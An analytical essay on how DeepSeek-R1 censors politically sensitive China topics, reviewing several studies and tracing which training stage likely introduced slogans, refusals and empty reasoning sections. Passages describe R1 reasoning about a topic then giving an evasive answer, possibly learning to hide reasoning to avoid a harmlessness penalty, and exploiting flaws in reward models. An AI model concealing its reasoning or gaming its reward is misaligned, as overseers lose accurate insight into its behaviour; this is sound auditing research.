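The laptop copies that seemed uncensored in January 2025 were distilled models, so they couldn't show how R1 itself behaves outside DeepSeek's service. The largest test of R1 outside that service is the R1dacted study, which Naseh and colleagues published in May 2025. They say they ran all their experiments on released open-weight models, but they don't specify which machine or company hosted R1. Their results should therefore be checked to see whether they measured the weights alone.

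### How the researchers collected the questions

They began with the 404 Archive of China Digital Times, a media organization that saves articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They drew a long list of sensitive keywords from 1,965 of these articles and other material on the site, then reduced it to 96 topics with ChatGPT's help. The topics include people such as Xi Jinping, events such as the Tiananmen protests, and broader subjects such as Taiwan.

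The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help produce 1,164 questions about the topics. For each historical event, for example, they used nine questions from fixed templates and five that GPT-4o wrote for that event. They took many more questions from two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million posts. They kept posts that contained a sensitive keyword, then used GPT-4o to select the clearly worded English questions about China.

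They then removed any questions that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, and any that R1 neither refused nor answered with a template. This left 10,030 questions, about 45 percent from Reddit, 45 percent from Twitter and 10 percent from the GPT-4o set.

The set contains only questions that R1 censored, so R1's censorship rate on it is 100 percent and other models were bound to look less censored. DeepSeek-V3 censored 13 percent of the set, and R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained, censored none.

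A second, balanced test gives a meaningful censorship rate. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, phrased as an ordinary user might ask them, and the researchers put all 2,880 to R1. It censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90 percent of them on another 20. These figures put the overall rate above 90 percent. R1 censored less often on a few topics, including the Great Leap Forward (67 percent), smog and the death of Lei Yang in police custody (73 percent each), and the Dalai Lama (77 percent).

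Thirty questions are a small sample for any one topic. A model with a 90 percent chance of censoring each question on a topic would censor all 30 about 4 percent of the time. But if that were the rate for every topic, only about four of the 96 topics would have all 30 questions censored, and 66 did.

As a rough check, about 1,030 of the 1,164 machine-written questions in the first set remained at the end, so R1 must have censored at least 88 percent of them. Both figures apply to topics on which Chinese censors had already deleted articles. The rate for all questions about China would be lower, perhaps much lower.

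### Slogans far more often than apologies

Of the 10,030 censored responses, 97.3 percent were template answers and 2.7 percent were refusals. R1 left its reasoning section empty in both cases.

When the researchers asked for the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan has been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times", that the Chinese government opposes all separatist schemes, and that reunification under the Communist Party will surely come. The reply contained nothing about how the movement began or who supported it. When they asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 gave the fixed apology about being "helpful and harmless".

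*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) also found template answers in R1, so they didn't result from how Naseh and colleagues chose their questions. The study compared the political bias of six models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. R1 had the highest average score, which the study attributes to its "pre-templated, nationalistic replies" on China.

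The two forms may correspond to two kinds of subject. The Party wants people to repeat its position on Taiwan, so whoever writes the training examples can supply it. It prefers silence about the 1989 killings, so an apology works better there. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found a similar split in smaller models distilled from R1. They tended to refuse questions about controversial historical events and criticism of leaders. On questions that challenged China's sovereignty, they more often skipped their reasoning and answered without refusing.

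The Chinese assessment limits refusals of harmless questions, which also gives a developer a reason to prefer template answers. One might expect a ratio of 97 to 3 from a company that trained with this test in mind, though the ratio could have other causes.

Even these high rates leave out some slanted answers. For the later tests, the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge whether a response was censored, and told it to count only refusals and slogans that didn't address the question. Partial answers and answers with factual errors didn't count as censored, so a response that steered the narrative could go uncounted if it contained some substance.

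### Other languages and other tasks

All 10,030 questions were in English. To see whether the language mattered, Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, then asked R1 the translated questions.

| Language | Censored | Refusals among censored responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by construction) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
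| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The Chinese figure is more informative than the English one, because only the English questions had gone through the selection. R1 censored nearly every question again in Chinese, so its original failures weren't due to chance or to the English wording. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese.

Naseh and colleagues suggest that the rates may reflect how much attention each language received during alignment training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, describes the general-purpose part of its SFT data as predominantly Chinese and English. If there were few political examples in Farsi, the 61 percent rate in Farsi means much of what R1 learned in Chinese and English carried over. In that case, the model must have learned to respond to the subject of a question and not just to certain words.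 The rate could be lower in Farsi because the behavior carried over incompletely, but also because of poor translations or R1's weaker grasp of the language.

R1 almost never refused questions outside English. It refused about 270 of the English questions but only about two of the Chinese ones. Radio Free Asia saw the same pattern in the app, which apologized in English and gave a slogan in Chinese. The apologies may come from English safety examples that had little to do with China, and the slogans from examples written to produce them. That would explain the gap, but nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the examples.

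The controls also depended on what the user asked R1 to do. R1 wouldn't answer questions about banned subjects, but the researchers saw no censorship when they asked it to summarize texts about them or translate the texts into another language. They tested both tasks on English translations of the 1,965 deleted articles and on 55 Wikipedia pages about sensitive subjects.

This suggests that the political training examples were mostly questions. A model that has learned to answer "What happened in 1989?" with a slogan may still behave normally when asked to shorten a text. Summarizing also relies less on the model's own knowledge, because the facts are already in the prompt. But the researchers give no counts and don't describe checking whether R1 dropped or softened particular facts, so the result is stronger evidence against frequent refusals and slogans than against slanted summaries.

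The reported results are also good evidence that R1's slogans and apologies came from its weights, because none of them looks like the work of a service filter. DeepSeek's website deletes answers that contain sensitive terms, and summaries of banned articles would be full of such terms. A similar filter between R1 and the researchers would probably have blocked many of the summaries.

### What an empty reasoning section indicates

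R1 writes its reasoning between two markers and then writes its answer, all as one continuous sequence of tokens. When R1 censors a question, it writes the closing marker directly after the opening one. Training has made R1 very likely to end its reasoning immediately for that question, and likely to then answer with a particular statement.

Training on examples that pair sensitive questions with an empty reasoning section and a prepared reply would teach R1 to skip its reasoning on those questions and give that reply. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, therefore take suppressed reasoning as a sign that the model has memorized its response. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually answers the same questions when it does reason, so its weights hold information that the memorized response leaves out.

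But an empty reasoning section does not prove censorship. Rager and colleagues measured how often skipped reasoning coincided with refusal in a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals from a distilled 70-billion-parameter model, not R1 itself. The model skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses without reasoning were refusals. If half the set consisted of refusals, the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64 percent of the other responses. Some of these non-refusals without reasoning were long statements of the Party's position, which are also a form of political content control. Others were harmless answers of three sentences or fewer.

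Skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause refusals by itself. When the researchers made the model answer 100 harmless questions with an empty reasoning section, it refused only three, including one about types of tea.

They also looked for a smaller effect in the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities for the next token. At the start of each answer they took the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Okay", once with an empty reasoning section and once after normal reasoning. They then divided the first difference by the second:

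S = (Sorry − Okay, reasoning empty) / (Sorry − Okay, normal reasoning)

The ratio was 3.43 ± 1.21, and Rager and colleagues conclude that skipping the reasoning makes a refusal more likely. That follows only if both differences are positive. For a harmless question, one would expect "Okay" to score higher than "Sorry", which makes the differences negative, and a ratio above one would then mean that a refusal had become less likely. The three refusals in 100 are easier to interpret and suggest a weak effect at most.

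Evidence from distilled models may not apply to R1 either. *Steering the CensorShip* reports that its distilled models skipped their reasoning on at least 60 percent of sensitive prompts and rarely on others. Naseh and colleagues found almost no skipped reasoning in models from the same family, so test settings evidently make a large difference.

In the instructions that accompany the weights, DeepSeek warns that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on "certain queries", which can make their answers worse. The warning doesn't mention politics. The models may have learned to skip reasoning during their second round of SFT, which *DeepSeek-R1* describes. That round used about 800,000 examples, of which about 200,000 had nothing to do with reasoning tasks. For these, DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data, and it included no reasoning before the replies to simple queries such as "hello".

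Political examples could have entered in the same way. V3 is not a reasoning model, so its examples about Taiwan would contain only a question and a reply. If DeepSeek copied them into R1's data unchanged, R1 would have learned to reply without reasoning first, even if nobody intended to suppress the reasoning. Rager and colleagues also caution that their method can't distinguish intentional training from an unintended side effect. But copying alone doesn't easily explain why V3 censored only 13 percent of the questions that R1 censored.

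Safety RL could also have trained R1 to leave its reasoning section empty. In DeepSeek's final RL stage, the harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness score covered only the final answer. If R1 had described the 1989 killings in its reasoning and then declined to discuss them in its answer, the scoring model could still have rated the response unsafe because of the reasoning. An empty reasoning section would have avoided that penalty. DeepSeek also scored replies to each general prompt for either safety or helpfulness, not both, so a safe but unhelpful reply to a safety prompt lost no points.

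RL can strengthen a habit of skipping the reasoning, but the long official statements in a fixed style more likely came from SFT examples. Those examples could also explain the missing reasoning.

### An audit that compared reasoning with answers

In June 2025, Qiu and colleagues published an audit of cases where R1 did reason, checking whether its answers left out content from the reasoning. They tested the original R1 through DeepSeek's own API, so their results reflect both the weights and whatever the company had added around them.

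The prompts were in Chinese. R1 gave no answer on 12 of the 646 topics. On the other 634, its reasoning always contained at least one keyword from the topic. The researchers calculated a relevance score by dividing the number of these keywords in the answer by the number in the reasoning. If the reasoning contained four keywords and the answer contained one of them, the score was 25 percent.

For 72 topics, or about 11 percent, the score was zero, meaning that R1 reasoned about the topic but gave an answer containing none of the topic's keywords. None of the 20 baseline topics scored zero. Most of the 72 involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. R1 was most likely to drop the keywords in answers about legal institutions, politics and history, and never did so in answers about technology or the environment. The sensitive topics also scored lower overall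 than the baseline, both for specific events (p = 0.001) and for broader issues (p = 0.029).

To estimate what R1 should have answered, the researchers then gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the expected answer. They compared the vocabulary of these expected answers with that of R1's actual answers. Words such as "transparency" and "government" were often missing from R1's answers, while "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, appeared more often than in V3's. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies suggest "covert filtering" between the reasoning and the answer.

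The comparison with V3 is weak support for this. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a single model that produces both the reasoning and the answer in one output, whereas the researchers believed that R1 passes its reasoning to a separate base model, which writes the answer. V3 is a different model with its own style and political controls, and it received R1's reasoning as a prompt, so its text doesn't show what R1 would have written without interference. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "comment", "dimension", "objective" and "core", which V3 may have used because it was appraising that reasoning.

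The keyword counts don't have this problem, because R1 wrote both texts. The figure of 72 is approximate, since an answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords and there are only 20 baseline topics. Still, the example answers the researchers print are plainly off the subject, so R1 did sometimes reason about a sensitive topic and then avoid it in the answer.

A filter is a less likely cause. In DeepSeek's account of its service, software checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3, which judges the response against safety standards that include compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. The system then decides whether to retract the conversation. A retraction would leave the user with no answer, whereas these 72 cases produced fluent answers about something else. DeepSeek may not have disclosed everything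 its service does, but the simpler explanation is that R1 learned in training to end some discussions with an evasive answer, which requires no separate filter. Putting the same prompts to the downloaded weights would test this, but the audit didn't do so.

### Why the host can change the result

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In the R1dacted tests, R1 skipped its reasoning on nearly all the sensitive questions in Chinese, but in the audit it reasoned about nearly all the sensitive topics in Chinese. The higher censorship rate in the earlier study came from R1 itself, and the distilled models censored almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues wrongly attribute that rate to the distilled models.

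Part of the difference may come from the prompts. "Please comment on this social issue" is an instruction, and R1 refused instructions much less often than questions. The host's settings may matter more. DeepSeek recommends making R1 reason before every answer, and it may have set up its own API that way. In that case, the API would have answered more freely than the bare weights, even with a filter attached.

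Such settings might also explain why R1 answered differently on another host, Amazon's cloud service AWS. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1's answers departed from the group's in all ten categories, but the copy on AWS showed no such departure. On 100 questions about American politics, the two copies were nearly indistinguishable.

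The two copies should have the same weights, so this difference could mean that the political controls come from a filter added by a host. But the controls could also be in the weights, because a host can weaken a trained behavior. If AWS made R1 reason before every answer, or gave it its own system prompt, the same weights could have produced ordinary answers there and slogans elsewhere.

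## DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1 compared stage by stage

R1 has political content controls in its weights, but testing R1 alone can't show which stage of training introduced them. Comparing it with V3, DeepSeek's general chat model, and R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, can help. All three were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they share the same pretraining and differ only in their post-training.

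### How DeepSeek made the models

DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* and in the supplement to its 2025 Nature article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to the supplement, DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. It didn't deliberately include AI-generated text, but noticed that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

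DeepSeek hasn't said whether it screened this text for political content. It did screen the text for benchmark questions and removed about six million texts in mathematics alone, so it had the means to remove other material on a large scale. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades the company's disclosures, gives it zero for explaining how it acquires data. The report quotes only a general statement that DeepSeek uses "technical methods" to acquire and filter public text.

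DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL to V3-Base without any SFT. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used a longer training process for R1.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions to reasoning problems, a step it calls the cold start. R1-Zero had drafted many of these solutions, and V3 and human annotators had cleaned them up. DeepSeek then applied RL on reasoning problems, much as it had for R1-Zero, but added a reward for keeping the reasoning in the intended language.

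DeepSeek then had the model from the RL stage write more than 600,000 solutions, added general examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on all of it. A final RL stage, which rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct reasoning, turned this copy into R1.

| Stage | Starting model | Training data | Room for political examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL with fixed rules | V3-Base | Over 80,000 questions in math, code, science and logic | Almost none |
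| R1: cold-start SFT | V3-Base | Thousands of worked solutions | Very little |
| R1: reasoning RL | The cold-start model | The same kinds of questions as for R1-Zero | Almost none |
| R1: large SFT round | V3-Base again | 804,745 examples, including 177,812 general ones | Yes |
| R1: final RL | The model from the large SFT round | Reasoning questions, plus 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Yes |

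The restart narrows down where political controls could have entered R1. R1 inherited no weights from the cold start or the reasoning RL, only the solutions that the resulting model wrote. Any political behavior learned in those stages would have had to pass into R1 through hundreds of thousands of answers about mathematics, programming, science and logic.

Political content controls are much more likely to have entered through the general examples in the large SFT round. These cover creative writing, role-playing, translation, factual questions and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took some of them from V3's SFT data. It has published three examples from the full SFT collection: a math problem, a programming exercise and a poem. Only the poem is a general example, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 177,811 include any about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

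The final RL stage is equally opaque. DeepSeek trained two reward models (models that score answers), one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, on answers ranked for each quality. It hasn't published the 12,000 harmlessness questions or the rankings, so outsiders can't tell whether a slogan about Taiwan ranked above a factual history of its independence movement.

DeepSeek did not train R1 from V3's weights, but V3 supplied some of R1's general training examples, wrote the reasoning for others, and judged some of the solutions to reasoning problems. V3's political controls could therefore have reached R1 through the data.

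### Why R1-Zero is the natural control

For both R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek used an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If two of four answers to a math problem are correct, the rewards might be 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives A values of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

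R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules. One checked the answer against a known solution or ran the model's code against tests, and another checked that the reasoning appeared between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that the model being trained can learn to exploit their flaws during large-scale RL.

If the Tiananmen question had slipped into this data, a program would have had no solution to check answers against. An account of the killings and a slogan would have earned the same reward if both had the right format. Each reward would then have equaled the group's average, so training would have favored neither answer. Any control in R1-Zero therefore almost certainly came from V3-Base.

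This argument has a small gap, because the logic data included what DeepSeek calls "knowledge-intensive" multiple-choice questions from the web. If one of them asked about Taiwan's status and its answer key gave the official position, RL would have rewarded that position. DeepSeek doesn't mention any such question. RL on math also changes weights that help produce political answers, so those answers might shift, but its rewards would not push them toward the Party's position.

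R1's tendency to leave the reasoning section empty on political questions very probably comes from the large SFT round or the final RL stage, because its earlier fine-tuning stages trained it to reason. Its cold-start examples consisted of long reasoning. In its reasoning RL, as in R1-Zero's training, the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, and a model that skips its reasoning on a hard math problem will usually lose the reward.

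### The missing political test

No published study appears to give usable counts of how V3-Base or R1-Zero answers politically sensitive questions, so there are no prompts, rates or hosts to compare. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with V3 and the distilled models, but all of these models had been through supervised fine-tuning.

China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's "V3 base model" gave complete answers to 52 percent of a set of sensitive questions in Chinese. The tested model seems to be the V3 chat model that DeepSeek released in December 2024 rather than V3-Base, since the article also calls a later update of that chat model a base model. The figure therefore can't show how V3 behaved before post-training.

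R1-Zero's design gives good reason to think that its own RL didn't teach it the Party's position. But without a direct test, we can't conclude that R1-Zero answers freely, because V3-Base may already have leaned toward official accounts or lacked others.

Anyone can test R1-Zero against R1 directly, because DeepSeek released the weights of both. To avoid favoring either model, the questions could come from a balanced set like the 2,880 that Naseh and colleagues put to R1.

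The answers would still need careful reading because R1-Zero is poor at conversation. It scored 46.6 percent on IF-Eval, a benchmark for following instructions about format, compared with 83.3 percent for R1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7 percent and R1 scored 87.6 percent. An answer that wanders off the subject might reflect this weakness. R1-Zero may also switch languages partway through an answer, which would make it hard to compare English with Chinese.

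A refusal by R1-Zero also wouldn't show that DeepSeek had removed anything from the pretraining text, because the model could have learned the refusal from that text. V3-Base was trained on many answers by OpenAI's models, and R1-Zero could have learned phrases of apology from them. The crawled pages may also have included answers from censored Chinese chatbots.

### What the Chinese SimpleQA scores reveal

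DeepSeek itself has made the most direct statement about timing. Chinese SimpleQA is a benchmark of factual questions in Chinese, many of them obscure. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 did worse than V3 on this benchmark mainly because of "its tendency to refuse answering certain queries after safety RL". It added that R1 could have scored over 70 percent without safety RL.

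The current version of the paper keeps the scores but omits the explanation from the paragraph that discusses them. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change. The omission isn't a retraction, and DeepSeek had access to the intermediate models and their answers when it wrote the original explanation.

The current version also gives scores for three intermediate models, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, which DeepSeek doesn't list among its released models.

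| Model | Last training stage | Correct on Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining | Not published |
| V3 | V3's own SFT and RL | 68.0% |
| R1-Zero | RL with fixed rules | 66.4% |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 58.8% |
| Dev2 | Reasoning RL | 64.2% |
| Dev3 | Large SFT round | 66.9% |
| R1 | Final RL | 63.7% |

The score fell by 3.2 points between Dev3 and R1. This fits the remark about safety RL, since harmlessness rewards were introduced at this stage. There was no comparable drop after the large SFT round, and Dev3 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero, which was not trained on V3's SFT data.

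The scores alone would be weak evidence of refusals, because other changes in training had larger effects. Dev1 scored 7.6 points below R1-Zero after training on a few thousand reasoning examples that had little to do with politics. The drop after Dev3 could also include more wrong answers, and only DeepSeek's remark connects it with refusals.

R1 scored 30.1 percent on the English version of the benchmark, against 24.9 percent for V3, but trailed V3 by 4.3 points on the Chinese version. R1 evidently hadn't become worse at recalling facts in general. This offers some support for the idea that refusals on Chinese subjects lowered its Chinese score, although the two benchmarks also contain different questions.

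The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret. Dev3 scored 66.9, so 70 can't be the score of the model just before the final stage. DeepSeek may have run the final stage without the harmlessness rewards, or it may have counted only the questions that R1 tried to answer. In the second case, R1 must have refused at least 9 percent of the questions, since 63.7 correct answers per 100 questions is 70 percent of 91 attempts.

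Even under a more cautious reading, removing the refusals would have to add more than 6.3 points. Each refused question can add at most one correct answer, so if refusals explain the whole difference, R1 must have refused over 6 percent of the benchmark. A general test of facts probably contains few questions as sensitive as those about Tiananmen, so refusals at that rate would suggest that R1 had also begun refusing less sensitive ones, perhaps about Chinese history or officials.

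DeepSeek didn't say which questions R1 refused, and "certain queries" needn't mean political ones. The word "refuse" also doesn't fit the R1dacted results well, since R1 answered nearly all the Chinese questions with slogans and refused only about two. DeepSeek may have counted slogans as refusals, because a slogan that doesn't contain the requested fact also earns no point, but the published scores can't show whether it did.

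V3 had the highest published score of DeepSeek's models even though it also has political controls, so a model can evidently have such controls without losing much on this benchmark. Dev3's good score therefore doesn't prove that the large SFT round was free of political examples.

### How V3 answered the questions that R1 censored

V3's responses show how much political control DeepSeek's earlier post-training had already produced. Naseh and colleagues asked V3 all 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. V3 gave template answers to 1,296 and refused 48, or 13.4 percent in total. Most of the refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre.

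V3's mix of censored responses was much like R1's, with refusals making up 3.6 percent of V3's and 2.7 percent of R1's. In the NDSS study, V3 also gave the same fixed apology as R1. The two models seem to have learned similar replies, as one would expect if they shared some SFT examples. They differ mainly in how often they give these replies.

The researchers kept only questions that R1 censored, which excluded any that V3 might have censored but R1 answered. The set therefore can't show that R1 was more than seven times as censored as V3, or whether V3 was stricter on some subjects.

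Two other tests didn't select questions in this way. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model card for its retrained version of R1, describes a multilingual set of over 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that R1 censored about 85 percent of the questions and V3 about 73 percent. China Media Project's figures come from the second test, in which the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai put 50 China-related questions to several models. An AI model classified each answer as complete, evasive or a refusal.

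| Test | Questions | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 in English that R1 had censored | 13.4% censored | 100% censored (by selection) |
| Perplexity | About 1,000 in several languages | About 73% censored | About 85% censored |
| SpeechMap.ai | 50 in Chinese | 48% without a complete answer | 70% without a complete answer |

R1 was more restricted than V3 in both tests that didn't select for R1's failures, by about 12 and 22 percentage points. The SpeechMap.ai gap is only 11 questions, and the other result comes from Perplexity, which was promoting a product that removed R1's censorship. Still, both results suggest that R1 was moderately stricter than V3 and that V3 was already heavily controlled.

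Selection exaggerates the gap by raising R1's rate, but it doesn't easily explain why V3's rate was so low. In Perplexity's test, R1 censored about 85 percent of the questions and V3 censored 73 percent. Even if V3 censored all of the 15 percent that R1 answered, the remaining 58 percentage points would have come from questions that R1 also censored. V3 would therefore have censored at least 58 out of every 85 questions that R1 censored, or 68 percent.

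The gap between 13 and 73 percent must therefore have another cause. Perplexity's judges looked for evasive or "overly sanitized" answers, whereas Naseh and colleagues counted only refusals and slogans that failed to address the question. So only Perplexity's judges might count an answer that described Taiwan's politics from Beijing's point of view. V3 may also have been stricter in Chinese than in English, and Perplexity's questions may have been more provocative than the Reddit and Twitter posts that make up most of the R1dacted set.

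General safety rules explain little of Perplexity's result, because American models were willing to discuss most of what V3 withheld. On the same questions, GPT-4o censored nothing, o3-mini censored about 1 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 5 percent.

The host could also have affected the 13.4 percent figure. Naseh and colleagues accessed V3 through Microsoft's Azure AI Services with the default settings, and they may have run R1 elsewhere. If so, part of the gap could come from the difference in hosts, as with R1's unusually ordinary answers on AWS.

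V3's 1,296 template answers very probably came from its weights, because Microsoft has little reason to make a model praise the Chinese government. The source of the 48 refusals is less certain, because a general safety filter might react to questions about a massacre. If Azure's settings made V3 more open, V3's own censorship rate would be higher than 13.4 percent. Perplexity's host is also unknown, so neither test isolates the effect of the weights.

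A tester could remove both problems by running both models on the same machine and asking them the same balanced set of 2,880 questions. Naseh and colleagues used this set only on R1.

### What could have made R1 stricter than V3

R1's wording probably comes largely from V3's SFT data, but that doesn't explain why R1 gives slogans and apologies more often than V3 does. DeepSeek must have changed something between V3 and R1, either in the large SFT round or in the final RL.

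DeepSeek may have added new political examples to the SFT data. It had to assemble a new collection anyway, and if the examples contained no reasoning, they would also explain R1's empty reasoning sections. DeepSeek doesn't mention adding political examples, but it describes the general data so briefly that the omission is only weak evidence against this.

The distilled models are evidence against this explanation. DeepSeek trained them on the same collection of about 800,000 examples, without RL. If that collection had contained enough political examples to make R1 censor most sensitive questions, the distilled models should have learned to do the same, but they censored at most 0.3 percent of the R1dacted questions. The conflicting results in *Steering the CensorShip* weaken this evidence.

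The final RL stage explains the higher frequency more naturally. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question about Taiwan, two of them slogans and 14 factual. If the harmlessness model gives each slogan a reward of 1 and each factual answer 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The slogans then get an advantage A of about +2.6 and the factual answers about −0.4. Training on many such questions would make slogans the usual reply instead of an occasional one.

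DeepSeek's remark about safety RL also points to the final RL stage. It is the most direct evidence for that stage, and it comes from the people who trained the model. The fall in the Chinese SimpleQA score between Dev3 and R1 is weak evidence for the same stage.

It is less clear why the final RL would have affected R1 more than V3. V3 had also been through RL, and DeepSeek says it built R1's final stage on V3's pipeline, with a similar distribution of training questions and ranked answers. If the rewards were nearly the same, the political behavior should be too. R1's visible reasoning may explain the difference, because it counted toward the harmlessness score and V3 has no such reasoning.

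R1 may also have learned to exploit a flaw in a reward model. DeepSeek observed this with the helpfulness model, when R1's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell. A harmlessness model that overrated official language could similarly have pushed R1 toward slogans. R1 could then have become stricter than DeepSeek intended, though the company would still have supplied the preference for official language.

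Greater general caution is unlikely to explain why R1 was more guarded than V3 on Chinese politics. DeepSeek tested both models without their service filters on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics. R1 refused 5.6 percent of the questions and gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent, compared with 8.1 and 17.6 percent for V3. None of the test's 28 categories covers politics, so the results don't show how DeepSeek scored political answers during training.

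The evidence best fits a combination of the two stages. SFT examples, some of them from V3, probably supplied the slogans and apologies, and the final RL probably made them much more frequent. The distilled models are a problem even for this explanation. If Dev3 gave slogans as rarely as they did, in only 0.3 percent of answers, at most about one in 20 groups of 16 answers would contain a slogan, and RL would have had little to strengthen. But Dev3 had a different base model, so it may have given slogans more often than the distilled models did.

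A political test of Dev3 would show how much of R1's behavior was there before the final RL, but outsiders can't run one without the weights. Repeating the last two stages without the political examples could also show this, and it needn't be very expensive. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 took 41,000 GPU hours, or about $82,000 at $2 an hour, not counting R1-Zero or the preparation of the SFT data. But it hasn't released the data needed to repeat those stages.

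## Models distilled from R1 and an experiment on Taiwan questions

Outsiders can't test Dev3, but they can download the six distilled models, which DeepSeek trained on the same SFT data. DeepSeek started from four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models. It trained each model on the roughly 800,000 examples two or three times and applied no RL afterward. If a distilled model censors questions that its starting model answers, the SFT data is the likely cause.

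The word "distilled" is slightly misleading here. *DeepSeek-R1* at one point describes the six models' training examples as generated with R1, but its more detailed account traces them to an earlier model and to V3. By that account, the finished R1 wrote none of them. The six models are therefore evidence about R1's training data, and they can't show whether training on R1's own answers would pass on its censorship.

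### Two very different measurements

Naseh and colleagues tested all six models on the 10,030 English questions that R1 had censored. *Steering the CensorShip* tested three of them on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable. A dash marks a model that the second study didn't test.

| Distilled model | Starting model | Censored (Naseh and colleagues) | Refused (*Steering the CensorShip*) | Skipped reasoning (*Steering the CensorShip*) |
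|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.26% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.29% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.29% | – | – |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.30% | 44% | 75% |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25% | – | – |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.15% | – | – |

In the first test, each model gave only 15 to 30 censored responses, most of them about the Tiananmen massacre. In nearly all of these, the model wrote something in its reasoning section and then refused or gave a template answer, which R1 itself rarely did. When the researchers asked one model how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "our virtual citizen credits", it used its reasoning section only to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company. It then answered with the fixed apology about "helpful and harmless responses".

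Both texts look memorized. DeepSeek's general SFT examples included questions about the model itself, and V3 and R1 give the same apology. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that the SFT data contained some censored examples. On these figures alone, one would guess that it contained very few.

The second test makes that guess hard to accept. Some of the refusals were probably ordinary caution, because many of the prompts seem to come from the collection that o3-mini-high mostly refused. But the same three models refused only 7 to 26 percent of 513 plainly harmful requests and skipped their reasoning on at most 5 percent. If they were reacting to danger, they should have refused and skipped their reasoning more often on the harmful requests than on the political ones.

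The refusal rates also understate the political controls. On another 33 to 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, the models skipped their reasoning and answered without a refusal phrase. Many of these answers followed the government's position.

### Topics that Llama answers and its distilled version refuses

Rager and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model generate the topics they tested it on, instead of using a fixed list of questions. They wrote the start of the model's reasoning, such as a statement that it remembers the full list of topics to avoid, and let the model continue with the list. They then had it write six requests about each new topic and respond to them. If it refused at least half the time, they counted the topic as forbidden and used it to start another list.

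To check the method, they ran it on Tulu 3, whose developers have published its safety training data. The method recovered about 30 of the 36 topics that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse.

The distilled model refused topics in every China-related category that the researchers report, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and the Chinese political system. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model DeepSeek started from, answered questions in all of these categories. The distilled model listed many of the topics in Chinese. One topic was any content that might damage China's national image and interests, which closely resembles a ban in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. None of the China-related categories appeared when the researchers asked the model directly what it refuses to discuss.

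This before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that the political controls came from the SFT data, because DeepSeek gave the model no other training. The effect might be indirect. The data taught a Llama model to identify itself as a Chinese company's assistant, and Llama's pretraining text may have included enough about Chinese censorship for the model to imitate one. But imitation wouldn't easily explain why the model skips its reasoning and uses the same stock phrases as R1.

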